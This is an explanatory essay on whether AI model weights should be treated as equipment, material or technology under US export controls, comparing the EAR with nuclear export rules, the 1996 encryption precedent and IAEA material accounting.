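# Are AI Model Weights Equipment, Material or Technology? Export Law and the Nuclear Categories

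## Model weights and the laws that sort exports

Model weights are the numbers in an artificial intelligence (AI) model that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights, the model's architecture, the code that runs it and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer's help. The US government licenses exports of many sensitive goods and much sensitive know-how. Since January 2025, the Commerce Department has twice tried to bring the most capable AI models into that system. It first issued a general rule, which it stopped enforcing four months later. In June 2026, it sent letters that put two models from the developer Anthropic under a licence requirement for 18 days.

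Neither attempt settled what kind of thing weights are. US nuclear export rules offer a way to approach the question. They sort exports into equipment (such as a reactor vessel), material (such as plutonium) and technology (such as design data for a plant), and attach different duties to each. Weights have something in common with all three. The comparison is only an analogy, because no nuclear statute governs weights. They fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The nuclear rules are still useful for comparison because they are old and detailed, and their drafters had to work out how to control a machine, a substance and a body of know-how that all serve the same dangerous purpose.

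The category determines which controls apply. Suppose a US developer wants to put a copy of its weights in a foreign data centre. If weights are like equipment, the developer needs a licence based on what they can do, and the foreign operator needs consent before moving them to a third country. If they are like material, the operator must also guard, measure and account for them for as long as they exist. If they are like technology, the controls depend on who gets to learn from them. An export can then take place in a California office when a foreign engineer opens a file, and publishing the weights removes them from the licensing system.

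### What weights are

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes how developers produce model weights. They begin with an architecture, which is a set of mathematical operations and their arrangement, and write it in computer code. At that stage the model's outputs are nonsense. The developers then train the model on large quantities of data, while optimisation algorithms evaluate its outputs and adjust the weights, a very long list of numbers that make the results of some operations count for more and others for less. After enough rounds the outputs become useful.

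The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about 2 terabytes and fit on a single disk drive. Sending them over a line that carries 10 gigabits a second takes about 27 minutes. The copy is exact, and the original stays where it was. Making another copy doesn't require the large cluster of advanced chips that was needed to train the model.

BIS regarded the weights as the part worth protecting because architectures and supporting code are often public, or at least easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train. It also said that a thief can copy the weights and send them anywhere in the world "instantaneously". A 2-terabyte file would take more like half an hour, which is still fast enough to be a concern.

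To get an answer from a weights file, someone also needs the model's architecture, which determines where each number goes in the calculation, and software to carry the calculation out. They also need a group of AI chips, because a 2-terabyte model does not fit in the memory of one. The code may be free to download, but the best chips are themselves subject to export licensing. The 2025 rule covered chips as well as weights, though BIS's stated concern about chips was training, because developers need large clusters of advanced chips to produce the most capable models.

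Most people use a leading model through an app or an application programming interface (API). They send questions and receive answers, while the weights stay on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls. The developer can log requests, refuse them or close an account. Someone who holds the weights can run the model offline, retrain it for another purpose and pass on copies, and the developer cannot stop them. Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights to themselves for commercial and safety reasons, while developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download.

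The 2025 rule distinguished between holding weights or chips and using them. BIS focused on where weights and large chip clusters are physically located, and placed no new restrictions on access through apps and APIs. It changed this approach for chips in November 2026 with a rule on remote access to advanced computing, which BIS (2026) presented as treating remote access more like physical shipment. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, the new licence requirement covers chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. A chip's owner may now need a licence because of a customer who only uses the chip remotely.

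### Who licenses what in a nuclear export

Two US agencies handle the core of nuclear export control. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses equipment and material under Part 110 of its rules, and the Department of Energy authorizes technology and assistance under Part 810. Stony Brook University's *Nuclear Export Control Regulations* summarizes the division as hardware and nuclear material on one side and technology and services on the other.

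eCFR's *Part 110—Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Material*, the government's online text of the NRC's rules, lists the equipment and material that nobody may export without a licence. The equipment list covers reactors, plants for enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel, and components especially designed for them. The material list covers special nuclear material (plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched in uranium-235), ordinary uranium and thorium, other radioactive substances, and the heavy water and graphite that some reactors use.

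The Energy Department's power has a different source, the Atomic Energy Act, which bars people from engaging, "directly or indirectly", in the production of special nuclear material abroad unless the Secretary of Energy authorizes it. The Department of Energy's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016) explains that the Secretary needs the State Department's concurrence and must consult the Defense and Commerce Departments and the NRC. Part 810 is fundamentally a control on helping, and its "technology" includes assistance as well as technical data. The department uses the NRC's equipment lists to decide which technology is covered, so know-how is controlled because it relates to a listed item.

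The Section 123 agreement sits above both. It is a treaty-like agreement that US law requires before major nuclear exports to a country. The two governments promise that the buyer will use the goods peacefully and ask for consent before passing them on, and that they will exchange information about what has moved. The Energy Department also considers whether a country has such an agreement when it decides how freely US companies may share technology there.

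### One reactor sale

Suppose a US company sells a power reactor to a utility in a country that has a Section 123 agreement with the United States. The US government would treat this single sale as at least five exports.

The pressure vessel, the steel container that holds the reactor core, is equipment. To export it, the company applies to the NRC for a specific licence, which names the exporter and the item. The fuel is material, which the NRC also licenses. Very small shipments of enriched uranium can leave under a standing permission, but at 5 per cent enrichment the limit is about 400 grams a shipment, far less than the tens of tonnes a large reactor core needs.

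The Energy Department instead regulates the export of design and operating manuals. If the buyer's country is on the department's list of approved destinations, the company can send most of them without applying first, but it must report that it has done so. If the country is not on the list, the company needs the Secretary's specific authorization. Technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel needs that authorization even when the buyer is in an allied country.

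Then the engineers fly out to train the utility's staff. Even if they carry no documents, they are still exporting, because Part 810 counts instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting as assistance, according to the definition on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations. But a foreign visitor who joins a public tour of an American reactor, and sees only what any member of the public may see, receives nothing that Part 810 covers, according to the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*.

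The NRC leaves the steam turbine out of its definition of a reactor facility, and the Energy Department leaves it out of Part 810, because coal and gas plants have turbines too. The Commerce Department handles nuclear-related goods that the NRC does not license, including reactor simulators and maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in uranium enrichment.

Ten years later the utility wants to send its used fuel to a third country for reprocessing. This is a retransfer, which generally needs the Energy Department's authorization. According to the eCFR, the requirement extends to special nuclear material produced from the exported goods, so it covers plutonium that formed inside the reactor and has never been in the United States. If the utility wants to pass on the manuals, the department expects the US exporter to have an agreement with the utility that bars further transfer until the exporter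 has the department's written approval. Control over the fuel therefore depends on promises between governments, while control over the manuals depends on a contract between companies and the US company's willingness to enforce it. Which arrangement applies to model weights matters for controlling copies passed on after the first export.

### How the EAR sorts the same things

Commerce uses a different set of three headings. In BIS's *Part 772*, the definitions section of the EAR, an "item" is a commodity, software or technology. A commodity is any article, material or supply other than software or technology. Software is a collection of programs fixed in a tangible medium. Technology is information necessary for an item's development, production, use, installation, repair and so on, and it can take any form from a blueprint to a conversation.

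The Commerce Control List, which names the items that BIS controls most closely, is more finely divided. Each of its ten subject categories has five groups, lettered A to E: equipment, test and production equipment, materials, software, and technology. An entry's code therefore shows how BIS has classified the item. The 2025 rule put the weights of certain closed models in entry 4E091, where 4 stands for computers and E for technology.

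The table shows where the two systems differ. Under BIS's *Part 734*, the EAR does not cover items that the NRC or the Energy Department exclusively controls, so the right-hand column gives the heading each kind of item would fall under if the EAR governed it.

| What leaves the country | Nuclear rules | EAR heading |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor vessel | Equipment (NRC) | Commodity |
| Enriched uranium | Material (NRC) | Commodity |
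| Use of a reactor-design computer code | Technology (Energy Department) | Software, if the program itself goes abroad |
| Operating manual | Technology (Energy Department) | Technology |
| Training visit | Technology, as assistance (Energy Department) | Technology, as far as it conveys information |

The nuclear rules separate equipment from material, but the EAR treats both as commodities. Although the control list gives them separate letters, exporters of a controlled alloy and of a controlled furnace apply to the same bureau for the same kind of licence. Classifying something as "material" therefore has fewer consequences at Commerce than at the NRC, where it brings measurement and accounting requirements.

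Software is harder to classify, since the nuclear rules have no separate category for it. The Energy Department treats the use of computer codes as one form of nuclear technology, and Stony Brook University tells its researchers that the NRC's controls on reactor equipment include software. The EAR does give software its own category, separate from goods and technology. BIS nevertheless classified model weights as technology in its 2025 rule, even though it described AI models as software programs when it explained the rule.

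That choice had little practical effect, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the rule was still part of the regulations, and the EAR's definitions still included "Model Weights" in August 2026. On 2 December, Gayed (2026) reported in an investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, that BIS had formally repealed the rule. The classification is still good evidence of how one agency saw weights after a long review, but it is a poor guide to how such a control works, since no exporter ever had to comply with it.

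### Export, retransfer and licence

The NRC defines "export" narrowly, as physically transferring equipment or material to a person or international organization in a foreign country. Reactor vessels and fuel rods can only be moved physically. Carrying model weights abroad on a disk would fit the definition well enough, but sending the same file over a network probably would not.

The EAR's definition is much wider. BIS defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States, by any means. Showing controlled technology to a foreign person, or telling them about it, is a "release", and a release inside the United States also counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule applies to technology and to source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not to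 object code, the form that machines run. If weights are technology, a developer in San Francisco may therefore need a licence before a foreign employee can inspect them. If they are more like object code, the employee can inspect them without a licence, and only sending the file abroad is an export.

The definition of an export also excludes sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad if strong encryption protects it from end to end, nobody else gets the means to decrypt it, and the sender does not deliberately store it in an arms-embargoed country. An encrypted copy of a model's weights could therefore be stored on a server in Norway without being exported, but nobody could run the model there until someone decrypted the weights.

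The NRC defines retransfer as transport from one foreign country to another. The EAR calls that a reexport, and also defines an "in-country transfer" as a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country. If a data-centre company in Kuala Lumpur handed its copy of some weights to the firm next door, that would be an in-country transfer under the EAR, but it would fall outside the NRC's definition because the weights would not have crossed a border.

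Finally, a licence is permission, but the agencies grant it differently. The NRC has general licences, which anyone may use without applying, and specific licences, which it issues to a named person after reviewing an application. The Energy Department makes the same distinction but calls its permissions authorizations. BIS uses "licence" only for permission it has issued. It allows some classes of exports without an application through "licence exceptions", which are roughly equivalent to the NRC's general licences.

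### Five questions to put to weights

Regulators gave vessels, uranium and manuals different rules because the three behave differently once they leave the country. Five questions show how they differ. No single answer determines whether something is equipment, material or technology, and some answers will matter more than others.

Equipment and material are easier to track by quantity than technology is. Inspectors can count reactor vessels and weigh uranium, and the NRC sets some of its thresholds in grams. Counting manuals achieves less, because a reader may remember what they say. A file of model weights has a definite size, but unlike the mass of plutonium, that size depends on how the contents are recorded. Storing a model at one byte per parameter instead of two halves the file size, and the model can still do nearly the same work.

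It also matters whether the original holder still has the item after someone else gets it. A company that ships its only vessel no longer has one, which limits how many it can export, and stealing fuel from a store creates a shortage that can be detected at the next inventory. When someone photocopies a manual, however, nothing is missing. Material accounting depends largely on theft leaving a shortage, so accounting for something that people can copy would need another way to detect a loss.

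The third question is whether the item does a job itself or teaches a person to do it. A reactor vessel holds a chain reaction whether or not anybody understands the physics. A manual is useful only if somebody reads it, which is why the Energy Department is so interested in training visits and the nationality of employees. An AI model can write working code for a user who cannot program, and it can also teach that user to program.

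The usefulness of controlling an item also depends on what else is needed to use it. Generating nuclear power requires both fuel and a reactor. A government that cannot control everything required may manage by controlling the scarcest item. For model weights, the scarcest other requirement is probably chips. If so, the usefulness of a control on weights may depend on how well the control on chips is working.

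The last question is whether an export can be recovered. One of the NRC's general licences covers fuel elements that replace damaged ones, on condition that the replaced elements return to the United States within a reasonable time. The condition makes sense because a fuel element is in only one place, so once returned it is no longer abroad. An engineer who has learned a procedure still knows it after returning the manual. Similarly, a data-centre operator can delete a file of model weights when its licence ends, but the developer then needs some way to know that it was the only copy.

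## Weights as equipment: the case for and against

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines nuclear equipment through a list in Part 110 of its regulations, *Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Material*. The list names eight kinds of facility: reactors, and plants that enrich uranium, separate lithium isotopes, reprocess used fuel, make new fuel, convert uranium and plutonium from one chemical form to another, produce heavy water, or use particle accelerators to make special nuclear material. It also includes equipment or components for all of these except the accelerator plants. None of its headings mentions software, contrary to what Stony Brook University tells its researchers.

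A component generally belongs on the nuclear equipment list if its maker "especially designed or prepared" it for a nuclear facility. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Illustrative List of Nuclear Reactor Equipment Under NRC Export Licensing Authority* describes a reactor pressure vessel as a metal vessel especially designed or prepared to contain a reactor's core and able to withstand the operating pressure of the coolant. This definition requires both a purpose and a level of performance, so a strong tank made for a chemical plant would not qualify. Other countries control much the same equipment because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2014) revised Part 110 to match the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments follow common guidelines on nuclear exports.

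The NRC has issued a general licence for exporting certain reactor components, but not pressure vessels, to 35 destinations. Exporters who use it must report what they send, and they may not use it to ship an essentially complete reactor in pieces. Otherwise, a company must apply for a specific licence. The application must list everyone who will receive the item, the dates of the first and last shipments, the foreign facility and the total dollar value. It must also explain the end use in enough detail for reviewers to judge whether the export is justified. The licence has an expiry date, and its holder may ship only for the stated purpose and only what the foreign plant needs. The holder needs an amendment to change the quantity, but not the price.

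The NRC applies four criteria even to exports of lesser components. The item must be under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, which include inspections. Nobody may use it for nuclear explosives, and the recipient country may not pass it on without US consent. The export must also not be "inimical to the common defense and security". Most of these criteria concern what happens after delivery, so a similar licence for weights would cover much more than the transfer of a file across a border.

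### The functional argument

One can argue that weights are equipment because they resemble a pressure vessel in four ways. They do a job themselves instead of teaching a person to do it. They are the finished product of a costly manufacturing process. The developer delivers them as a distinct object, and governments want to control them because of what they can do. If the resemblance holds, the same kind of licence should suit both.

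Weights perform many tasks themselves. In explaining its 2025 rule, BIS noted that AI increasingly lets laypeople write code or use scientific tools that used to require specialized skills, and it expected advanced models to support powerful cyber operations. In those cases the user gets a result without acquiring the skill, much as a utility gets heat from a reactor. But BIS was also concerned that a model could give non-experts protocols and troubleshooting advice for making chemical or biological weapons. Somebody still has to carry out that advice in a laboratory, so in this case the model works more like a manual. How closely weights resemble equipment therefore depends on which danger the government is trying to prevent, and the same weights can pose both.

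The manufacturing comparison holds only for the first copy. A company that has forged one pressure vessel must buy more steel and forge again to make a second. A buyer who cannot make vessels has to return for each one, which gives the exporting government repeated chances to refuse. A buyer of weights can copy them, and so needs the developer only once. Weights are also not finished in the way a vessel is, because whoever holds them can retrain them for a purpose the developer never intended.

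A licence could easily identify the file an exporter sent by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. But if the recipient alters a single weight, the fingerprint changes completely and the file looks like a new item. Counting copies is even harder. To serve many customers, a data centre normally loads the same weights onto many groups of chips, so one file can become hundreds of working copies. An inspector who found 300 copies would not know from the number whether anything was wrong.

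The NRC's phrase is a poor guide to what general-purpose models can do. A model trained specifically to design pathogens would meet a test of special design, but an equally dangerous general model that had picked up the same ability from its training data would not. The EAR's similar phrase, "specially designed", raises the same kind of difficulty, because BIS excludes software developed for general purposes, with no particular commodity in mind.

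BIS can avoid this problem by listing an item directly with a technical threshold, as it did in 2025 when entry 4E091 covered closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. But the amount of computation used in training is only an indirect guide to what a model can do, whereas the pressure a vessel can withstand is a direct measure of the vessel's capability.

### The encryption precedent

The US government has treated a digital file like equipment before. In 1996 the State Department still controlled many encryption products as munitions. That November, President Clinton's Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), set the terms for moving them to the Commerce Department's list. Clinton wrote that encryption software needed control because of its "functional capacity, rather than because of any possible informational value", so officials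 were not to treat it as "technology" under the EAR.

Clinton's order ruled out one category for the software but did not call it equipment. The Commerce Department worked out the rest in December in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control List* (1996). The bureau, which later became BIS, kept encryption software in a software entry, 5D002. It added a note that for licensing purposes it would treat this software "in the same manner as a commodity" in entry 5A002, which covers encryption systems and equipment (full text in the Federal Register, 1996). Exporters therefore faced the licensing requirements for equipment but could not use the licence exceptions available for commodities.

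The bureau took the functional reasoning quite far. It continued to control encryption software that was already public, though it did not generally control public software. It also applied the regulations to source code on a diskette but not to the same code printed in a book.

BIS still classified encryption know-how as technology, under a separate entry, 5E002. Americans also needed a licence to train foreigners with the intent of helping them develop controlled encryption products abroad, though teaching cryptography in a classroom did not by itself establish that intent. BIS could divide AI in the same way, treating weights as equipment and training methods as technology.

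The reasoning also covered source code. In a memorandum in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1996), Clinton wanted it treated as a product because a computer can "easily and mechanically" turn it into object code. He also wanted the definition of export to include making encryption software available for transfer outside the United States. Under that rule, a programmer could export encryption software by putting it on a server, which the NRC's definition of export as a physical transfer would not have covered.

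Source code was hard to classify because programmers read it and learn from it, and US courts later treated it as a form of speech. Weights are easier in this respect because a person learns almost nothing from reading the numbers. Nearly all of their value therefore comes from running them.

But the comparison with encryption weakens because running a language model can produce an explanation of how to make something, while an encryption program produces scrambled text that teaches the reader nothing. BIS's concern about weapons protocols is about information of this kind. Clinton's reasoning therefore supports treating weights as equipment more strongly when the danger is a cyberattack that the model carries out than when it is advice that the model gives.

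The precedent is also narrow, so weights would need their own rule. The order applied only to encryption products moving from the munitions list, and the bureau said it was distinguishing them from other software under the EAR. Clinton also decided that the availability of comparable products abroad would not oblige the Commerce Secretary to grant a licence.

The functional reason has outlasted some of the controls it justified. It still appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items*, a section of the EAR last updated in February 2025. But according to the bureau's guidance, publicly available encryption source code is no longer subject to the EAR once the bureau has received an email notice.

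### Are weights software?

If weights were software under the EAR, BIS could closely copy its approach to encryption by keeping them in a software entry and licensing them like equipment. But the definitions make it difficult to classify weights as software. Software consists of programs, and BIS defines a program as a "sequence of instructions to carry out a process" in a form that a computer can execute or that can be converted into one. A weights file contains the numbers that the computer multiplies by, while the instructions to multiply and add are in the running code.

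Weights could be called instructions in numerical form, because they account for most of an AI model's behaviour, as instructions do in an ordinary program. The same code can translate French with one set of weights and write malware with another. But this stretches the definition of a program, since the figures in a spreadsheet also change its results and are not considered a program.

Packaging also complicates classification. A developer can put the architecture, the running code and the weights into one executable file, which would be software under any interpretation. If packaging decided the classification, an exporter could change its product's category by putting the weights in a separate file.

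BIS's explanation of the 2025 rule fits the narrow reading. BIS called AI models "software programs" but described weights as numerical parameters. A whole model can be software without its parameters being software, so BIS did not contradict itself by listing the weights as technology. It could also have called them a commodity. A list of numbers is an odd sort of article or material, but the encryption rule shows that BIS can license a file as it would a commodity without calling it one.

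Weights do nothing without code, but this is a much stronger argument against calling them software than against treating them as equipment. An empty pressure vessel cannot sustain a chain reaction, yet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines the vessel by itself as a "utilization facility", the legal term that covers most reactors. It does the same for the main coolant pump, the complete control rod system and the machine that refuels a reactor while it runs. In the EAR, a "major component" is an assembled element without which the finished item does not work, such as a car's engine.

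Weights resemble an engine in this sense, and they are the hardest part to replace. Regulators could borrow the NRC's rule against exporting a reactor in pieces. Without such a rule, an exporter could send a weights file in pieces and argue that none of them would run on its own.

### Unlimited copies and lasting leverage

A more practical objection is that equipment licences are designed for items that exist in limited numbers. A single application to the NRC may cover several shipments and destinations, but the licence still fixes a quantity, which means little when the recipient can copy the weights in minutes.

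The encryption rules offer a way round this. Under an "encryption licensing arrangement", which BIS still defines in the EAR, an exporter may send specified products to specified destinations "in unlimited quantities". In 1996 applicants had to name a sales territory and classes of end users. Today exporters generally report all sales every six months. A licence for weights could likewise name the model, the operator and the data centre, and allow unlimited copies there.

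That would solve the counting problem for honest operators, but it would not reduce the damage from a single diverted copy. A stolen pressure vessel can serve only one reactor, while a thief with a stolen weights file can run as many copies of the model as their chips allow.

A reactor exporter also keeps some leverage over the customer after delivery. The plant needs fresh fuel every year or two and spare parts for decades, and an equipment licence does not cover nuclear material, so the fuel requires separate permission. The NRC must stop licensing both equipment and fuel if the President finds that the buyer's country has materially violated its agreement with the United States. The same applies if a country that is not a recognized nuclear-weapon state tests a nuclear explosive or ends IAEA safeguards. The President can waive the ban, and another country may supply the customer instead,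 but the customer still risks losing fuel and parts. Model weights do not wear out or need refuelling, so an operator that has broken its agreement with the developer can go on running them as well as before.

The usual reply is that the operator still needs chips. In the 2025 rule, BIS required a licence to export either advanced chips or the most advanced weights to any destination, and it expected the two controls to work together. Chips fail, and a growing business needs more of them, so an operator that cannot buy new ones will eventually serve fewer customers. But until they fail, the chips it already has can run any model that fits in their memory. Refusing to sell it more limits the scale of use without ending it. Supply is also hard to cut off. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed.

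Updates provide a different kind of leverage, and the 1996 rule shows how a government might use it. The Bureau of Export Administration let companies export encryption with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop products that would let officials with legal authority read users' messages. Companies had to show progress every six months to renew this permission. Afterwards they could still support existing customers, but not with upgrades that strengthened the encryption. However, the rule put pressure on the American exporter, and a foreign customer who already had the software could keep using it.

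An AI developer could similarly withhold new models from an operator that broke the terms of a licence. Unlike a reactor that runs out of fuel, the operator's existing model would keep working as well as before. A company competing for customers might feel the loss of updates within months, but a group that wanted the old model for one dangerous task would not be affected.

A technical lock would make weights more like nuclear fuel. The EAR already covers "cryptographic activation", in which a manufacturer enables a product's encryption for a single unit or customer, for example with a licence key. A developer could export its weights in encrypted form and send a new key each month to hardware that decrypts them internally. The operator would then depend on the developer much as a utility depends on its fuel supplier, but only until someone copied the decrypted weights from the chips' memory.

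## Weights as accountable material: the case for and against

Regulators control a reactor's fuel more closely than its pressure vessel. Companies that hold nuclear material must measure it, guard it, report how much they have, and explain any gap between their records and their stock. If model weights were treated like nuclear material, everyone who holds a copy would have similar duties.

US law also identifies material differently from equipment. Under the definition in eCFR's *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material*, the online text of Part 74 of the NRC's rules, plutonium or enriched uranium counts as special nuclear material whatever its maker intended. The definition has no equivalent of the special-design test that applies to most nuclear equipment. The material approach would suit general-purpose models better, because it would cover a dangerous model even if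 its developer did not intend the danger.

### How nuclear accounting works

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons agree to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. The terms come from the IAEA's model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972). Each state accepts safeguards on all the uranium, plutonium and thorium in its peaceful nuclear activities, in its territory or under its control anywhere. The state keeps national accounts of this material, and the agency checks them with independent measurements.

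Safeguards are meant to detect promptly the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material to weapons or unknown purposes, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. INFCIRC/153 makes accounting the fundamental measure, supported by seals and other containment and by cameras and other surveillance. The full procedures begin once uranium is pure enough for enrichment or fuel-making. They end when the material leaves for a state that has taken responsibility for it, or when the IAEA decides that it is used up, too diluted to matter or practically impossible to recover.

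In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA describes a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The current figures are 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more). Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against treating these as the minimum for a bomb. The US Energy Department uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. Moore notes that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted that figure, so member states argue about the number partly because of the cost of inspections.

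The NRC has its own thresholds for US companies. Anyone with a licence to hold special nuclear material must keep records and report transfers from one gram upwards, and companies with more than 350 grams generally take a physical inventory at least once a year. Further duties depend on which of three categories the holding falls into. The table compares the thresholds for the upper two categories with the IAEA's figures, assuming the company holds only the material named.

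| Material | IAEA significant quantity | NRC moderate category | NRC top category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | More than 0.5 kg | 2 kg or more |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | More than 0.5 kg | 2 kg or more |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg | More than 1 kg | 5 kg or more |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg | 10 kg or more, if enriched to at least 10% | None |

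Companies in the top category report their stocks twice a year instead of once and test individual stages of processing for sudden losses. The NRC also singles out bomb-usable material that one person could carry off unnoticed. It excludes sealed items that weigh 50 kilograms or more and anything at least two metres long. Those exclusions would not cover a drive that holds 2 terabytes of model weights, which fits in a pocket.

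### The material balance

The central calculation in nuclear accounting starts with the opening stock, adds receipts, and subtracts shipments and the physically measured closing stock. The remainder is "material unaccounted for", which the NRC calls the inventory difference.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30. Its books say that 90 should be left, but staff find only 88:

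100 + 20 − 30 − 88 = 2 kg

The missing 2 kilograms is a quarter of a significant quantity, and holding that much would be just enough to put a US company in the NRC's top category. But the gap doesn't prove theft. The IAEA expects some difference in plants that process powders and liquids, because no measurement is exact. A 2-kilogram gap is unremarkable if the combined standard error of the measurements is 1.5 kilograms, but it needs an explanation if the error is 0.2 kilograms, a tenth of the gap. The agency also adds up the differences over several periods, since a thief who took 2 kilograms each time would have a significant quantity after four. Where a plant holds only countable items, such as complete fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero.

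The same calculation can be applied to copies of a weights file. If a data centre starts the year with three stored copies, receives one, deletes one and ends with three, the result is 3 + 1 − 1 − 3 = 0. The result is still zero if a thief copied one of the files during the year. Counting in bytes doesn't change this, and every file still matches its digital fingerprint. The IAEA would expect a result of zero from an honest operator with countable items, so the accounts would show no sign of the theft.

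The balance does catch some thefts. If somebody takes the drive itself, a copy is missing, just as a fuel assembly would be. If the thief leaves an extra copy on a machine that inspectors check, they will find four copies where the records list three. A surplus in a nuclear plant would normally suggest a mistake in measurement or bookkeeping, but for weights it would be more worrying than a shortage. However, inspectors will find the extra copy only if it stays on the premises, and a thief will usually want to move it.

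### Why weights look like material

Weights, like plutonium, are produced in large, expensive plants that few organizations can build, and they are much easier to move than the plants. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes an international AI agency, responds to the common objection that AI is intangible software. It argues that the objection may hold for the trained model but not for the process of developing one, which takes hugely expensive equipment and energy. This is a good reason to inspect the plants, but it is less helpful for material accounting, which would have to track the trained model itself.

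A single diversion could also be decisive. In 2024 the essay series Situational Awareness argued that none of the investment in AI would matter if China or others could steal the weights, since a finished model is only a large file. The comparison with plutonium understates the problem, because a thief can copy a stolen model.

The best argument for the material category is that its rules bind the holder of the material, whoever supplied it. Under the eCFR, a US company must keep records of all its special nuclear material "regardless of its origin or method of acquisition". A state with an INFCIRC/153 agreement cannot avoid safeguards by buying from a different supplier. When material crosses a border, the first state remains responsible for it until the second takes over.

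Suppose a developer supplies weights to a cloud company in Japan, which hires a contractor in Singapore to run them and then goes bankrupt. The developer has a contract with the Japanese company but may have none with the contractor. Under a material-style rule, the contractor would have to register and guard the weights simply because it had them. (US consent rights over plutonium made in exported reactors reach even further, and raise a similar question about models derived from exported ones.)

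This argument doesn't depend on the material balance, because a government can require every lawful holder to register and protect its copies even if nobody can prove that there are no others. The government would still need legal authority over those holders. For nuclear material abroad, it gets that authority through agreements with other governments.

### Who compares AI with fissile material

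Comparisons between AI and nuclear material are common, but they are usually about chips rather than weights. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that those adapting controls on fissile material mostly apply them to advanced computing hardware. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues (2024) argued in detail that chips suit such controls because they are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain, which lets governments control them in ways they cannot control data and algorithms. They also noted that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) included securing weights among their proposals against proliferation.

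Work from 2026 makes much the same distinction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that advanced chips resemble nuclear material in that both have civil and military uses, need heavy investment and can be counted, but it lists the copying of weights among the limits of the analogy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the IAEA's accounts, seals and cameras and sketches an equivalent for computing. Developers would attest to how much computation they used in training, the type and size of the model, the safety tests they had completed and any limits on where and how people may use it. None of this information would reveal how many copies of the model exist.

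Industry leaders have argued about the comparison more bluntly. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). NDTV reported that in April Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called this "lunacy" and "a lousy analogy", and said China already had plenty of computing power. Hong wrote in Digital Today that Huang also rejected a comparison between AI computing and enriched uranium. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who would use them. Huang's point about supply is still relevant, because the comparison with uranium is useful only if the controlled thing is scarce.

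Scarcity is also central to the fullest recent critique, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. The commentary argues that AI has no equivalent input, because chips get smuggled, rivals will eventually learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Trained models are software that people can copy and companies want to sell widely.

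This argument is more convincing about chips and algorithms than about closed weights. A developer can keep others from getting a particular file for as long as its security holds. But a rival wants the model's abilities, and it may get similar ones by training its own model or downloading an open one. Control over closed weights therefore delays rivals, and the length of the delay depends on how far ahead the model is.

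Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds. She argues that much of its usefulness does not depend on close similarity, and that we learn something from finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The material balance is a good example. Seeing why it fails for weights shows that a replacement would have to detect copying.

### What accounting would need

Nuclear accounting relies on conservation of mass, which can't reveal whether a weights file has been copied. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes copying even a file of several terabytes as trivial for someone with unthrottled access.

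The same problem arises in ending controls. The IAEA can end safeguards on nuclear material once it has been consumed, as fuel is in a reactor, or diluted until it is of no use for weapons. Those grounds would be very hard to satisfy for weights, because running a model doesn't use them up and deleting one copy doesn't prove that no others exist.

Inspectors also have ways of finding undeclared nuclear material. It gives off radiation that border detectors can pick up, and handling it leaves traces that inspectors can collect on swabs. Weights have no such physical signature. Once a thief has encrypted the file, it looks like random data, so even an inspector who opened the right drive might not recognize it.

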